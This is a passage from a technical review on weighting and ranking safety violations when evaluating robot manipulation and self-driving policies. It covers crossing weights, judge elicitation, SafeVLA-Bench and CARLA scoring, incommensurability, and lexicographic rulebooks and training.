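Here $G$ is the total reward for a drive. In a constructed example, the reward is 0 for parking, 1 for a successful drive and −9 for a crash. Driving and parking have the same expected reward when the probability of success is $p = 0.9$, so driving scores higher than parking for any car that crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. If each trip is 10 kilometres and a crash happens halfway, that is one crash every 95 kilometres. To require about 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to set the penalty at about 10,000 instead of 9.

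Knox and colleagues converted the nine published functions to kilometres per crash in the same way and compared them with estimates for human drivers. Under even the strictest function, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, but the gap is wide enough to allow for a large error in it.

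An evaluator can use the same method to compare two hazards. Suppose a robot can take a long route that always spends 10 steps in an empty keep-out zone, or a short route with a 1 in 10 chance of a single collision step. If one collision step counts as much as 45 keep-out steps, the long route costs 10 and the short one costs an expected 4.5, so the short route gets the better score. If everyone who works near the robot prefers the long route, either the exchange rate should be above 100 to 1 or the evaluator should not be using expected cost.

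A very high crash penalty early in training could teach a car never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. An engineer may therefore need different weights for training and evaluation. The training weights can change as often as necessary, but the evaluation weights should not change just because a policy does badly.

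In practice, researchers often adjust a single set of weights. Eight of the ten research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had changed the weights or terms by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. Weights chosen this way may suit only the training method and setting in which the researchers tested them. Knox and colleagues do accept revising a reward after watching a policy when its behaviour has changed the designer's understanding of what the task requires.

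Knox and colleagues also found that 13 of the 19 publications rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a driver from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Following the standard textbooks, they recommend that designers measure outcomes instead. By that standard, a warning margin like the one in ForesightSafety-VLA needs a justification, because it penalises a robot for working close to a hazard even when the robot causes no harm. Expected harm could justify the margin if the designer can show that the robot is more likely to hit something when it works that close.

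Only one of the ten publications examined in detail fully described its reward function, time-step length and the other settings that determine the total. Without the weights and time-step length, nobody outside the team can run these checks. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers self-driving cars, still finds that researchers pay too little attention to reward design.

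### Learning weights from several judges

Comparisons can also produce the weights. Suppose a judge says one collision step is worse than 20 zone steps but not as bad as 80. That judge's exchange rate is between 20 and 80. If the judge then says one collision step is worse than 40 zone steps, the range narrows to between 40 and 80. A few more questions give a usable estimate.

Real judges are not perfectly consistent, so researchers who learn rewards from comparisons often use a statistical model. A common choice gives the probability that a judge calls rollout 1 worse than rollout 2 as

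$$P(1 \text{ worse than } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C_1 - C_2)}}, \qquad C_j = \sum_i w_i n_{i,j},$$

where $n_{i,j}$ is the number of violating steps for hazard $i$ in rollout $j$. A program finds the weights that best fit the judges' answers. Two rollouts with equal costs should split the judges evenly, while a large difference in cost should produce near-agreement.

Knox and colleagues point out two limitations of learned rewards. Researchers have traditionally chosen the list of terms by hand and learned only the weights, so a hazard that nobody listed does not affect the score. Neural networks can avoid fixed lists, but there is no obvious way to tell whether a learned reward is right unless the right answer is known. Knox and colleagues consider it unacceptable to trust a learned reward blindly where safety is at stake, and suggest applying their own checks to it. An evaluator could, for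 instance, set some comparisons aside before fitting the weights and see whether the weights predict them.

The judges should also see measurements as well as video, with an explanation of what they mean for the object or person involved. Impacts of 210 and 500 newtons may look much the same on video, so a judge who sees only the video may treat them as equal.

Judges should answer separately before they discuss the results, because the first number someone mentions can influence everyone else. The group should include people with different things to lose, such as the robot's owner and someone who works beside it. Knox and colleagues note that which people a self-driving car affects, and how much weight their interests deserve, depend on the vehicle and the region.

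If the judges disagree, the result depends on how the evaluator averages their answers. Suppose three judges say that one collision step is as bad as 10, 45 and 200 zone steps. The ordinary average is 85. But if the evaluator asks what fraction of a collision step one zone step is worth, the same judges would answer 1/10, 1/45 and 1/200, which average to about 1/24, or 24 zone steps per collision step. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three answers, gives about 45 zone steps per collision step whichever way the question is asked, so it is the better choice for ratios.

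Even a well-chosen average can hide a disagreement about the ranking. The judge who said 10 would give B a total of 340 and C 260, and so prefer C on these two hazards. The other two would prefer B, because their exchange rates are above 15, the point where the order reverses. An evaluator who published only the average of 45 would report that B is safer than C, and readers would not learn that one of the three judges disagreed.

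## Testing whether the weights decide which policy looks safest

The three judges who valued one collision step at 10, 45 and 200 zone steps disagreed about policies B and C. If the comparison also includes policy A and the joint-limit steps, and a joint-limit step counts the same as a zone step, the judge who said 10 ranks C first, the judge who said 45 ranks B first, and the judge who said 200 ranks A first. An evaluator can calculate in advance the weights at which the order changes, then check whether reasonable people would choose weights on both sides of any of them.

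### Crossing weights

If all weights but one stay fixed, each policy's total cost is a straight line. With joint-limit and zone steps at a weight of 1 and a collision step at $w$, the totals for the constructed policies over 100 rollouts are

$$T_A = 640 + 2w, \qquad T_B = 360 + 4w, \qquad T_C = 80 + 20w.$$

A crossing weight is the weight at which two of these lines meet. The two policies have equal total cost there, and their order reverses. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two policies' violating steps for the hazard whose weight varies, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their costs from all the other hazards, the crossing weight is

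$$w^* = \frac{R_1 - R_2}{n_2 - n_1}.$$

For B and C this gives 280/16, or 17.5. The earlier figure of 15 left out the joint-limit steps, of which B has 40 more than C. The order of A and C reverses at 31.1, and the order of A and B reverses at 140. If the result is negative or the two counts are equal, no positive weight reverses the order.

| Weight of a collision step | Order (constructed), safest first |
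|---|---|
| Below 17.5 | C, B, A |
| 17.5 to 31.1 | B, C, A |
| 31.1 to 140 | B, A, C |
| Above 140 | A, B, C |

Publishing this table means readers don't have to agree on an exact weight. Someone who thinks a collision step is as bad as 40 to 100 zone steps can accept B without choosing a number. Someone whose range is 100 to 200 first has to decide whether a twentieth of a second in collision is worse than seven seconds in the zone.

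Varying only one weight can make a ranking look more secure than it is. B keeps its lead while $w$ grows eightfold, but that lead also depends on giving a zone step the same weight as a joint-limit step. The next table gives them different weights.

| Weight of a zone step (joint-limit step = 1) | C leads | B leads | A leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $w$ below 10 | 10 to 205 | above 205 |
| 1 | below 17.5 | 17.5 to 140 | above 140 |
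| 2 | below 30 | never | above 30 |
| 6 | below 25.6 | never | above 25.6 |

If a zone step has more than about 1.84 times the weight of a joint-limit step, B never comes first, whatever the weight of a collision. The expert in the earlier example who equated one zone step with six joint-limit steps would therefore never rank B first. Such tables become unwieldy with many hazards, but because the totals are still linear in the weights, a standard optimisation program can check, for each policy, whether any weights within the agreed ranges put it first.

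Crossing weights are also sensitive to noise in the counts. A and B cross at a weight of 140 because A has two fewer collision steps. If A had one collision step instead of two, it would overtake B at 93. With three, it would overtake B at 280, and with four, it never would. An evaluator should recompute the crossing weights on resampled sets of rollouts and publish the spread. If the spread is this wide, running more rollouts will help more than debating severity further.

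### Drawing the weights at random

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose a weight might draw thousands at random and report how often each policy comes first. The evaluator still has to choose how to draw them. The table shows three ways of drawing $w$ between 1 and 1,000, with joint-limit and zone steps again weighted at 1.

| Method of drawing $w$ | A leads | B leads | C leads |
|---|---|---|---|
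| Evenly between 1 and 1,000 | 86.1% | 12.3% | 1.7% |
| Evenly on a logarithmic scale | 28.5% | 30.1% | 41.4% |
| Evenly in $1/w$ | 0.6% | 5.0% | 94.4% |

In the first method, nine draws in ten are above 100. In the second, a third of the draws fall in each of the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000. The third method draws the fraction of a collision step that one zone step is worth from a uniform distribution. All three methods can seem neutral, but each gives a large share of its draws to a different part of the range.

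The logarithmic scale is the most defensible of the three because, like the geometric mean of the judges' answers, it gives the same result whichever hazard serves as the unit. But its result still depends on where the range ends. If the upper end is 100 instead of 1,000, C's share rises from 41% to 62% and A never leads.

Which policy looks safest also depends on how the draws are summarised. *One vector of weights, one vote* (Athanassoglou, 2013) proposes a ranking method for imprecise weights that uses ideas from voting theory. If each weight drawn on the logarithmic scale counts as one vote between each pair of policies, B beats C with 59% of the votes and beats A with 72%, although C comes first more often.

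Multiplying the counts instead of adding them still sets a trade-off between violations, since halving the joint-limit steps lowers the score exactly as much as halving the collisions. The tutorial *Add or Multiply?* recommends multiplication partly because it makes normalisation unnecessary, which removes one subjective choice. The products here are 48,000 for A, 72,000 for B and 24,000 for C, and a change of units would scale all three alike. But a policy with no collisions would score 0 however long it spent in the keep-out zone.

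### Two policies with opposite faults

SafeVLA-Bench provides enough detail to run this test on real policies. Fan and colleagues tested 18 policies on LIBERO, which has four suites of tabletop tasks for a Franka arm, and nine policies on 18 kinds of kitchen task from RoboCasa-365. Three policies appear in both groups. Each policy tested on LIBERO made 200 attempts per suite, and each policy tested on RoboCasa-365 made 900 attempts in total.

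The tasks and their success criteria stayed the same, and a program scored the recorded rollouts afterwards. It checks up to eight kinds of rule: three on contact force, and one each on displaced objects, tilt, slipping grasps, joint torque and self-collision. Each task has its own set of active rules, so a robot that has to slide a bottle into a wine rack gets no penalty for tilting it. A rollout counts as safe if it breaks none of the active rules.

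In the LIBERO-Spatial suite, the robot picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate. OpenVLA-7B pushed another object more than 5 millimetres in 10.0% of rollouts, and the robot's arm touched itself in 12.5%. The policy π0.5 pushed another object that far in 23.5% of rollouts, and the arm never touched itself. Each policy broke the force limit in 1.0% of rollouts, and neither broke the rules on torque or slipping.

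Fan and colleagues do not put weights on these rates, so the following calculation is not theirs. If a rollout with a displaced object costs 1 and a rollout with a self-collision costs $s$, the two policies tie when

$$10.0 + 12.5\,s = 23.5, \qquad s = 1.08.$$

The force violations add the same amount to both policies' scores, so their weight doesn't affect which looks safer. π0.5 looks safer if a self-collision counts more than 1.08 times as much as a displaced object, and below that OpenVLA-7B does. This threshold is so close to 1 that the choice depends almost entirely on whether the owner worries more about the arm or the crockery.

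The published safety rates count both faults equally and put OpenVLA-7B slightly ahead, at 78.0% against 75.5%. With 200 rollouts each, the difference is 44 unsafe rollouts against 49, which is well within sampling error. Fan and colleagues' 95% interval for OpenVLA-7B's safety rate is 71.8% to 83.2%. The difference in fault type is much more certain, since 25 self-collisions against none is unlikely to be chance. If the rollouts are independent, a rough 95% interval for the crossing weight is 0.5 to 2.

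Treating the rollouts as independent understates the uncertainty, because the faults cluster by task. OpenVLA-7B was safe in all 20 attempts when the bowl stood on the stove, but in only seven of 20 when it stood next to a box of cookies. The test conditions also matter. In a separate experiment with other starting positions and a longer time limit, π0.5 was safe in 85.0% of rollouts on the same suite, which is 9.5 points above its main result. That difference is nearly four times the gap between the two policies.

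Some rollouts also had more than one fault. OpenVLA-7B's fault rates add up to 23.5%, but only 22.0% of its rollouts were unsafe, so a few broke more than one rule. This overlap does not affect a weighted sum, which counts every fault. An evaluator who counts only the most serious fault in each rollout might get a different answer. Under that scoring, if three rollouts had both a displaced object and a self-collision, the crossing weight would rise to 1.2.

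The same two policies compare differently on the other tabletop suites. Each cell gives the percentage of rollouts with a violation, first for OpenVLA-7B and then for π0.5.

| Suite | Force | Displacement | Tilt | Self-collision | When OpenVLA-7B has the lower weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1.0 / 1.0 | 10.0 / 23.5 | not scored | 12.5 / 0 | A self-collision counts less than 1.08 displacements |
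| Object | 0.5 / 1.0 | 1.5 / 1.0 | not scored | 13.0 / 0 | A force violation counts more than 26 self-collisions plus one displacement |
| Goal | 21.0 / 23.5 | 10.0 / 9.5 | not scored | 3.0 / 0.5 | A force violation counts more than a self-collision plus a fifth of a displacement |
| LIBERO-10 | 13.0 / 22.5 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 3.5 / 6.5 | 0 / 0 | Always |

On LIBERO-10, which has longer tasks, OpenVLA-7B dominates π0.5, so the choice of weights doesn't matter. But OpenVLA-7B succeeded in only 41.0% of those attempts, against 88.5% for π0.5, and a robot that gets less far through a task may have fewer chances to hit anything. On the Object suite, π0.5 is safer under any weights people are likely to propose. On the Goal suite, the policies differ by at most five rollouts in 200, so another run could easily change the condition in the table.

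### Frequency and depth give different leaders

Fan and colleagues report several summary measures, and these disagree about who leads even without a change of weights. On the kitchen tasks, four measures have four different leaders:

- Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded most often, in 81.9% of attempts.
- RLDX-1-FT-RC365 had the highest share of safe rollouts, at 53.1%.
- π0 had the fewest rollouts that succeeded unsafely, at 12.3%.
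- π0.5 had the lowest Violation Severity Index, the average depth of each rollout's worst violation, at 0.195.

π0 has the worst severity index of all nine policies, 0.318. It owes its low share of unsafe successes partly to succeeding in only 32.4% of attempts, since a robot that hits a cupboard and then fails the task does not add to that share. The tabletop tasks show the same effect. OpenVLA-7B has the lowest average share of unsafe successes there (10.8%) and the third-worst severity index. Someone who wants to know how safe a robot is should therefore not rank policies by unsafe successes alone, because a policy can improve on that measure by failing more.

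The lead in safe rollouts is less meaningful than it seems because seven of the nine kitchen policies scored between 48.9% and 53.1%, and Fan and colleagues tested the policies in two groups with different random starting conditions.

### Moving the limits instead of the weights

Fan and colleagues also tested how much their rankings depend on the limits. They rescored the same rollouts under six moderate changes: a force limit of 100 or 500 newtons instead of 200, a displacement limit of 10 millimetres instead of 5, a tilt limit of 20 or 30 degrees instead of 15, and a torque limit about twice as high. They compared the new rankings with the original ones on three measures (safe rollouts, unsafe successes and the severity index) in five suites, for 90 comparisons in all.

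They conclude that the rankings survive moderate changes to the weights, and the averages support this. They measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of policies in the same order and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. Tau averaged 0.84, so roughly one pair in twelve changed order. The leading policy stayed the same in 72 of the 90 comparisons.

But 33 of the 90 comparisons could not have changed, because the new limit changed none of the figures. For example, no policy came near the torque limit, so doubling it had no effect. Fan and colleagues point this out and report the other 57 comparisons separately. In those, agreement averaged 0.75, and the leading policy stayed the same in 39, or about two-thirds.

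The force limit matters most. Raising it 2.5-fold, to 500 newtons, changed which policy had the most safe rollouts in all five suites. The rest of the order changed less, with an agreement of 0.68, meaning about one pair in six swapped. Halving the limit changed the leader in only two suites but changed the order more (agreement of 0.55). With the two-step minimum for force violations described earlier, the leader stayed the same in seven of 15 comparisons.

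Some of these changes at the top are trivial. VLA-Adapter led LIBERO-Spatial by a single rollout in 200, so almost any change could have displaced it. But on LIBERO-10, OpenVLA-7B led by five points and had broken the 200-newton limit less often than any other policy. Loosening the limit probably removed more violations from the other policies' scores than from its own. The benchmark can separate the safer half of these policies from the less safe half fairly reliably, but it can't identify the safest one unless people agree on how hard a knock has to be before it counts.

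The limits also affect the absolute figures far more than the rankings. The average share of safe kitchen rollouts is 26.3% with a force limit of 100 newtons, 49.1% with 200 and 76.8% with 500. When Fan and colleagues relaxed some limits tenfold, agreement between rankings fell to 0.53. They argue that this no longer tests the same rule, since a 50-millimetre limit does not separate touching an object from pushing it. That seems right, and is a good reason to test only limits that someone would defend.

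A weight sweep is still needed alongside these threshold tests. Self-collision is a yes-or-no rule with no threshold to adjust, so every variant counts OpenVLA-7B's self-collisions the same way. The threshold tests therefore can't show that the comparison between OpenVLA-7B and π0.5 depends on the weight given to self-collisions.

### Nominal weights and actual influence

A weight can also influence a ranking much less than its size suggests. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) studied this problem in composite indices such as the Human Development Index and university league tables, which are weighted averages of several indicators.

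In one of their examples, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three scores are unrelated and publications have a variance of 7 while the other two have a variance of 1, the squared correlation with the final score is 0.778 for publications and 0.016 for each of the others. Publications therefore have 49 times the influence. Giving all three the same variance does not fully solve the problem. If there is a correlation of 0.7 between teaching and administration, each has almost three times the influence of publications.

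Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices and found that the indicators' stated weights hardly ever matched their actual influence. In most cases, the indicators were too closely related for any set of non-negative weights to give them the importance the designers said they wanted.

They also describe an older measure, the effective weight, which suits a safety cost better. For a total $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the effective weight of hazard $i$ is

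$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(y,\ w_i x_i)}{\operatorname{var}(y)}.$$

The effective weights add up to 1 and show how much of the spread in the totals comes from each hazard. The table applies the formula to the three constructed policies.

| Hazard (constructed) | Effective weight, $w = 1$ | Effective weight, $w = 45$ |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-limit steps | 1.08 | −0.21 |
| Zone steps | −0.04 | −0.51 |
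| Collision steps | −0.03 | 1.72 |

With equal weights, the ranking depends almost entirely on joint-limit steps. With a collision weight of 45, collisions account for more than 100% of the spread in total cost, and the other hazards offset part of their contribution. A negative figure for a hazard means that policies with more of it tended to have lower total costs.

Paruolo and colleagues prefer a measure that cannot be negative, which in simple cases equals the squared correlation. For safety, the sign is worth keeping. With equal weights, the squared correlation between collisions and the total is 0.82, about the same as for joint-limit steps. Collisions seem highly influential, but the reason is that C collides most and has the lowest total. (Three policies are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but too few for a serious estimate.)

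In SafeVLA-Bench, the torque rule has the same weight as every other rule, but no policy broke it, so changing its weight wouldn't affect the rankings. In the kitchen, the share of rollouts with a displaced object varies by 1.3 percentage points between policies, while the share above the general force limit varies by 18. A displacement would have to count about 14 times as much as a force violation to create an equally large gap between the policies' scores. A single blow to a cabinet can also count twice in the kitchen, under the rule on contact with furniture and under the general rule on contact force.

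The designer of an index might raise the weights of indicators that have little influence, but the designer of a safety cost shouldn't, because a severity weight represents how bad a violation is, and the absence of torque violations doesn't make them more severe. Effective weights are still worth publishing, since a buyer can use them to see that a ranking labelled "safety" mostly reflects, for example, hard contact with cupboards.

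### How CARLA changed its penalties

The public leaderboard for CARLA, a driving simulator, shows what can happen when competitors optimise a weighted score. Each car's driving score is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, every infraction multiplied the factor by a fixed number $p_j$. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, in force since March 2025, instead adds up coefficients $c_j$ and divides. With $n_j$ infractions of kind $j$, the two factors are

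$$P_{2.0} = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}, \qquad P_{2.1} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}.$$

The last two columns below convert each infraction into the number of missed stop signs that would lower the factor equally.

| Infraction | $p_j$ (2.0) | $c_j$ (2.1) | Stop signs, 2.0 | Stop signs, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
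| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For a single infraction, the two formulas give nearly the same result. Hitting a vehicle, for example, gives a factor of 0.60 under the old formula and 0.59 under the new one. The results diverge as infractions accumulate, which can reverse the ranking of two cars. Under the old formula, a car that ran two red lights scored slightly worse than one that hit a pedestrian (0.49 against 0.50), but under the new formula it scores better (0.56 against 0.50).

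CARLA made the change for another reason. Competitors had worked out that a car could get a higher score by stopping early than by finishing the route. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, had analysed the problem and used the trick themselves. If infractions occur at a steady rate and each kilometre multiplies the factor by $I$ on average, a car that completes a fraction $x$ of a route of $L$ kilometres can expect a score of about

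$$100\,x\,I^{xL}.$$

The driving score is highest after $-1/\ln I$ kilometres, if the route is longer than that. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated $I$ at 0.43 for their own car, so it would score best by stopping after 1.18 kilometres, even though the routes averaged more than 10 kilometres. When they made the car stop early, route completion fell from 68.5% to 11.5%, but the driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. The penalty factor alone improved from 0.04 to 0.43, which a reader could easily mistake for a tenfold gain in safety.

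They note that no good entry on the official test completed more than 18.1% of the route on average, and infer that all the good entries stopped early, deliberately or not. They propose basing the penalty on infractions per kilometre instead of total infractions, so that the expected score would rise in proportion to the distance driven.

CARLA's new formula also rewards driving on if infractions occur at a steady rate. On a 10-kilometre route, a car whose infraction coefficients add up to 1 per kilometre would score 5 if it stopped after one kilometre and 9.1 if it finished. Stopping can still score higher when the danger lies ahead, and in that case the incentive to stop is a good one. For example, a car that drives half the route without an infraction has a score of 50, which falls to 33 if it finishes and hits two pedestrians on the way.

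CARLA advises against comparing scores from the two versions, because the new formula raises them overall. It says the coefficients reflect severity but does not explain how it chose them. In both versions, a car that finishes the route and hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway and hits nobody.

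## Ranking by priority when hazards should not be traded

Any set of weights implies that enough lesser violations outweigh a graver one. Some people reject this. Someone who works beside the robot may say that no number of worn gearboxes is as bad as a broken wrist, and may refuse to equate the two however the evaluator asks. The evaluator can then compare policies on the gravest hazard first and use the others only to break ties. Whether this respects the person's refusal depends on what they mean by it.

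### Two kinds of incommensurability

Philosophers call values incommensurable when they lack a common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* separates two claims that philosophers make with the word. The weaker is that no scale shows how much better one thing is than another, although people can still rank the two. The stronger is that neither thing is better and they are not equally good. The encyclopedia uses the word for the stronger claim, while Ruth Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) recommends it for the lack of a common unit.

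The weaker claim still allows a priority order. Without a common unit there is no rate for trading one value against another, but Chang notes that people can still rank items first, second and third, "as in a list of priority or importance". The worker's remark about gearboxes goes further and is an example of what the philosopher James Griffin called trumping, where any amount of one value outranks any amount of another.

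Someone who thinks that two hazards cannot be compared should not accept a priority order, because such an order ranks any two policies whose violation counts differ. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of people who are offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month and are usually indignant. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being capable of companionship, but he denies that companionship is worth more than money. Someone who refuses for similar reasons to compare an injury with a repair bill has not claimed that avoiding injuries takes priority.

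### The small-improvement argument

The main argument for the stronger claim also uses one of Raz's examples, a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would have to be better than the musical one. It does not seem to be, so the two original careers are not equally good.

The same argument applies to the constructed policies B and C. Suppose a site manager thinks that neither is safer than the other. An engineer then removes one of C's 20 joint-limit steps, which makes the new version safer than C. If B and C had been equally safe, the new version would also be safer than B. But the manager still thinks that neither is safer, because B has 240 more zone steps, C has 16 more collision steps, and one joint-limit step hardly matters beside either difference. If the manager's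 judgements are right, B is neither safer than C, nor less safe, nor equally safe.

Some philosophers reply that such judgements may only reflect ignorance, while others blame vague language. Gustafsson (2013) contends that the argument fails because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate. *The small improvement argument* (2008) similarly concludes that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in words like "better than". Chang accepts that the three usual relations may all fail to hold, but argues that the two options can still be comparable through a fourth relation, called being "on a par".

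The vagueness reply is plausible for robots, because a manager with only a rough exchange rate in mind would hesitate in the same way. Suppose the manager thinks a collision step is as bad as somewhere between 10 and 45 zone or joint-limit steps. At 10, C's total is 120 lower than B's, and at 45, B's is 440 lower than C's. Removing one joint-limit step from C changes either gap by only 1, so C still has the lower total at 10 and B still has it at 45. An evaluator should therefore ask for a range before concluding that no rate exists. If the manager accepts a range, the evaluator can publish the weights within it at which the ranking changes. If the manager rejects every range, the evaluator has to use a priority order or leave the pair unranked.

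### Whether a choice reveals a rate

A critic may object that the manager has to buy one robot anyway, and that the purchase reveals the trade-off. If zone and joint-limit steps count equally, choosing B over C implies that one collision step counts for more than 17.5 of them. On this view, refusing to name a rate only hides it from other people. A milder argument for using a rate is that a stipulated unit, such as money, might be good enough for practical purposes. According to Chang, Aristotle hinted at this even though he thought that some values lacked a common unit.

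The purchase is weak evidence of a rate because one choice gives only an inequality, and the manager might have tossed a coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two standards for a justified choice. One requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative. The other, which the economist Amartya Sen calls maximisation, requires only that it is not worse than any of them. Under maximisation, a manager who thinks neither policy is safer can buy B this year and C next year without a change of values, and there may be no single rate that fits both purchases.

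With this freedom, the manager could switch from B to C, and then from C to a version of B with ten more joint-limit steps. Each switch might be justifiable, but the company would end up with a worse robot than it started with. The philosopher John Broome replies that changing one's mind is not irrational if one repudiates the earlier choice. A company can take the simpler precaution of refusing any policy dominated by one it has already used.

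The critic's argument is stronger for a company that makes hundreds of such choices. If the choices are consistent, they narrow the rate to a range, and the people affected can reasonably ask to see that range.

### Comparing the gravest hazard first

A priority order works like the order of words in a dictionary, which is why mathematicians call it lexicographic. As *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) explains, the first entry in which two lists differ decides which list comes first. If $n_k(x)$ is policy $x$'s count for the hazard with priority $k$, then $x$ ranks ahead of $y$ when, for some $k$,

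$$n_k(x) < n_k(y) \quad \text{and} \quad n_j(x) = n_j(y) \ \text{ for all } j < k.$$

Suppose an evaluator puts collisions first, zone entries second and joint limits third. The constructed policies A, B and C have 2, 4 and 20 collision steps, so A ranks first, B second and C third. There are no ties, so the evaluator never looks at the other two columns.

The evaluator still has to choose the order of priority. Putting zone entries first ranks them A, C, B, and putting joint limits first ranks them C, B, A. B never comes first because it does not have the lowest count for any single hazard. As a compromise, it can still have the lowest weighted total, which happens when a collision step counts between 17.5 and 140 times as much as the others.

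No finite weight reproduces a priority order if the lesser costs can grow without limit. Suppose each step with a collision adds $w$ to the cost and each step with a zone violation adds 1. One policy has $z$ zone violation steps and no collisions, and another has one collision step and no zone violations. A priority order that puts collisions first always ranks the first policy as safer, but the weighted sum ranks the second as safer when $z$ exceeds $w$.

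A large enough weight can reproduce a priority ranking when the counts are whole numbers with an upper limit. For A, B and C, any collision weight above 140 gives the same ranking as putting collisions first. Guaranteeing this for all possible policies requires much larger weights. In a test of 100 rollouts with 200 control steps each, a policy can have at most 20,000 steps of any one violation. To reproduce all three levels of priority, a zone step needs a weight above 20,000 and a collision step a weight of about 400 million. If the most serious hazard has a continuous measure such as force, no finite weight is large enough, even when the range is bounded, because two policies can differ by an arbitrarily small fraction of a newton.

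### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe how the self-driving car company nuTonomy used priorities to specify its cars' behaviour. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. For speeding, they suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, possibly multiplied by the excess speed. They advise against a yes-or-no rule because a car that has to speed for a good reason should still speed as little as possible. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

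A rulebook ranks some rules above others but may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. If every pair is ranked, this is the same as a priority order.

In one example, an obstacle blocks the lane. The car can stop behind it, stay in the lane and pass close to it, or cross the lane boundary and pass at a safe distance. The rule against getting stuck ranks highest, so passing either way is better than stopping. If the rulebook doesn't rank lane-keeping against clearance, it doesn't rank the two ways of passing either. When Censi and colleagues ranked lane-keeping above clearance, their planner kept the car in the lane, close to the obstacle. When they reversed the order, the car crossed the boundary.

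In another experiment, the planner received input that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the oncoming lane, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane, because this gave the car more distance to brake and lowered the impact speed. When collisions in which the car was at fault ranked above collisions caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there, which was driving the wrong way. This ranking reduced the company's liability but made the impact harder, so anyone who ranks hazards by blame should check the effect on the people in both vehicles.

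Rulebooks can still use weights, because developers can merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. In a third experiment, the choice of weight affected where the car changed lanes before a junction.

The production rulebooks had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. They considered it settled that human safety should come first, but thought every other priority was open to discussion. They argued that public debate and regulation, rather than engineers, should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. Their experiments showed that a planner can follow such a priority order, but did not measure whether following it makes driving safer.

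*PoSafeNet* (2026) applies partial orders to robot learning. Its controller enforces safety constraints one after another, in an order that follows the stated priorities. Two constraints with no stated priority between them can go in either order, but the controller still needs a full sequence when it acts.

### Training a policy in priority order

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, built priorities into training. Their method narrows the set of acceptable policies one objective at a time. Written for costs, with $\Pi_0$ as the set of all policies, the definition is

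$$\Pi_i = \{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} : J_i(\pi) - \min_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\pi') \le \varepsilon_i\}.$$

$J_i$ is the expected cost for hazard $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the tolerance, or how far a policy may fall short of the best one. Unlike with a fixed limit on each cost, a designer who wants the safest possible policy doesn't need to know in advance how safe a policy can be.

One group of algorithms by Skalse and colleagues estimates the long-run value of every action for each objective. In each situation, the algorithms keep the actions that are within a tolerance of the best for the first objective, then narrow these by the second, and so on. Skalse and colleagues prove that this leads to the right policy under certain conditions, one of which is that the tolerance is smaller than the gap between any two actions' values. They call this condition "quite strong" because designers generally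 can't know the gap beforehand.

One study compared three of its algorithms with three constrained training methods, running each ten times on each of three simulated tasks. Safety took priority over task reward. In a grid world with unsafe squares and occasional random movements, one of the study's algorithms was the safest but earned no reward. Its other two were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned the most reward.

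The third task was to drive through a busy junction. None of the methods learned to avoid collisions, and their collision costs were about the same as those of a car that acts at random, but they still got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. For a safety evaluation, the result is a warning that a policy trained to put safety first can still be unsafe.

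*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several safety costs and trains from recorded data, so the robot does not have to explore. In its example, a car should first avoid collisions, then obey traffic rules, and only then consider comfort. Each cost has a threshold, and later stages choose among policies that stay below the earlier thresholds. A policy can therefore improve comfort by accepting a higher collision cost, as long as that cost stays below its threshold. The last stage also subtracts a weighted penalty for each cost from the reward, so its success depends on whether the weights keep the costs within their thresholds.

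### Steering a finished policy

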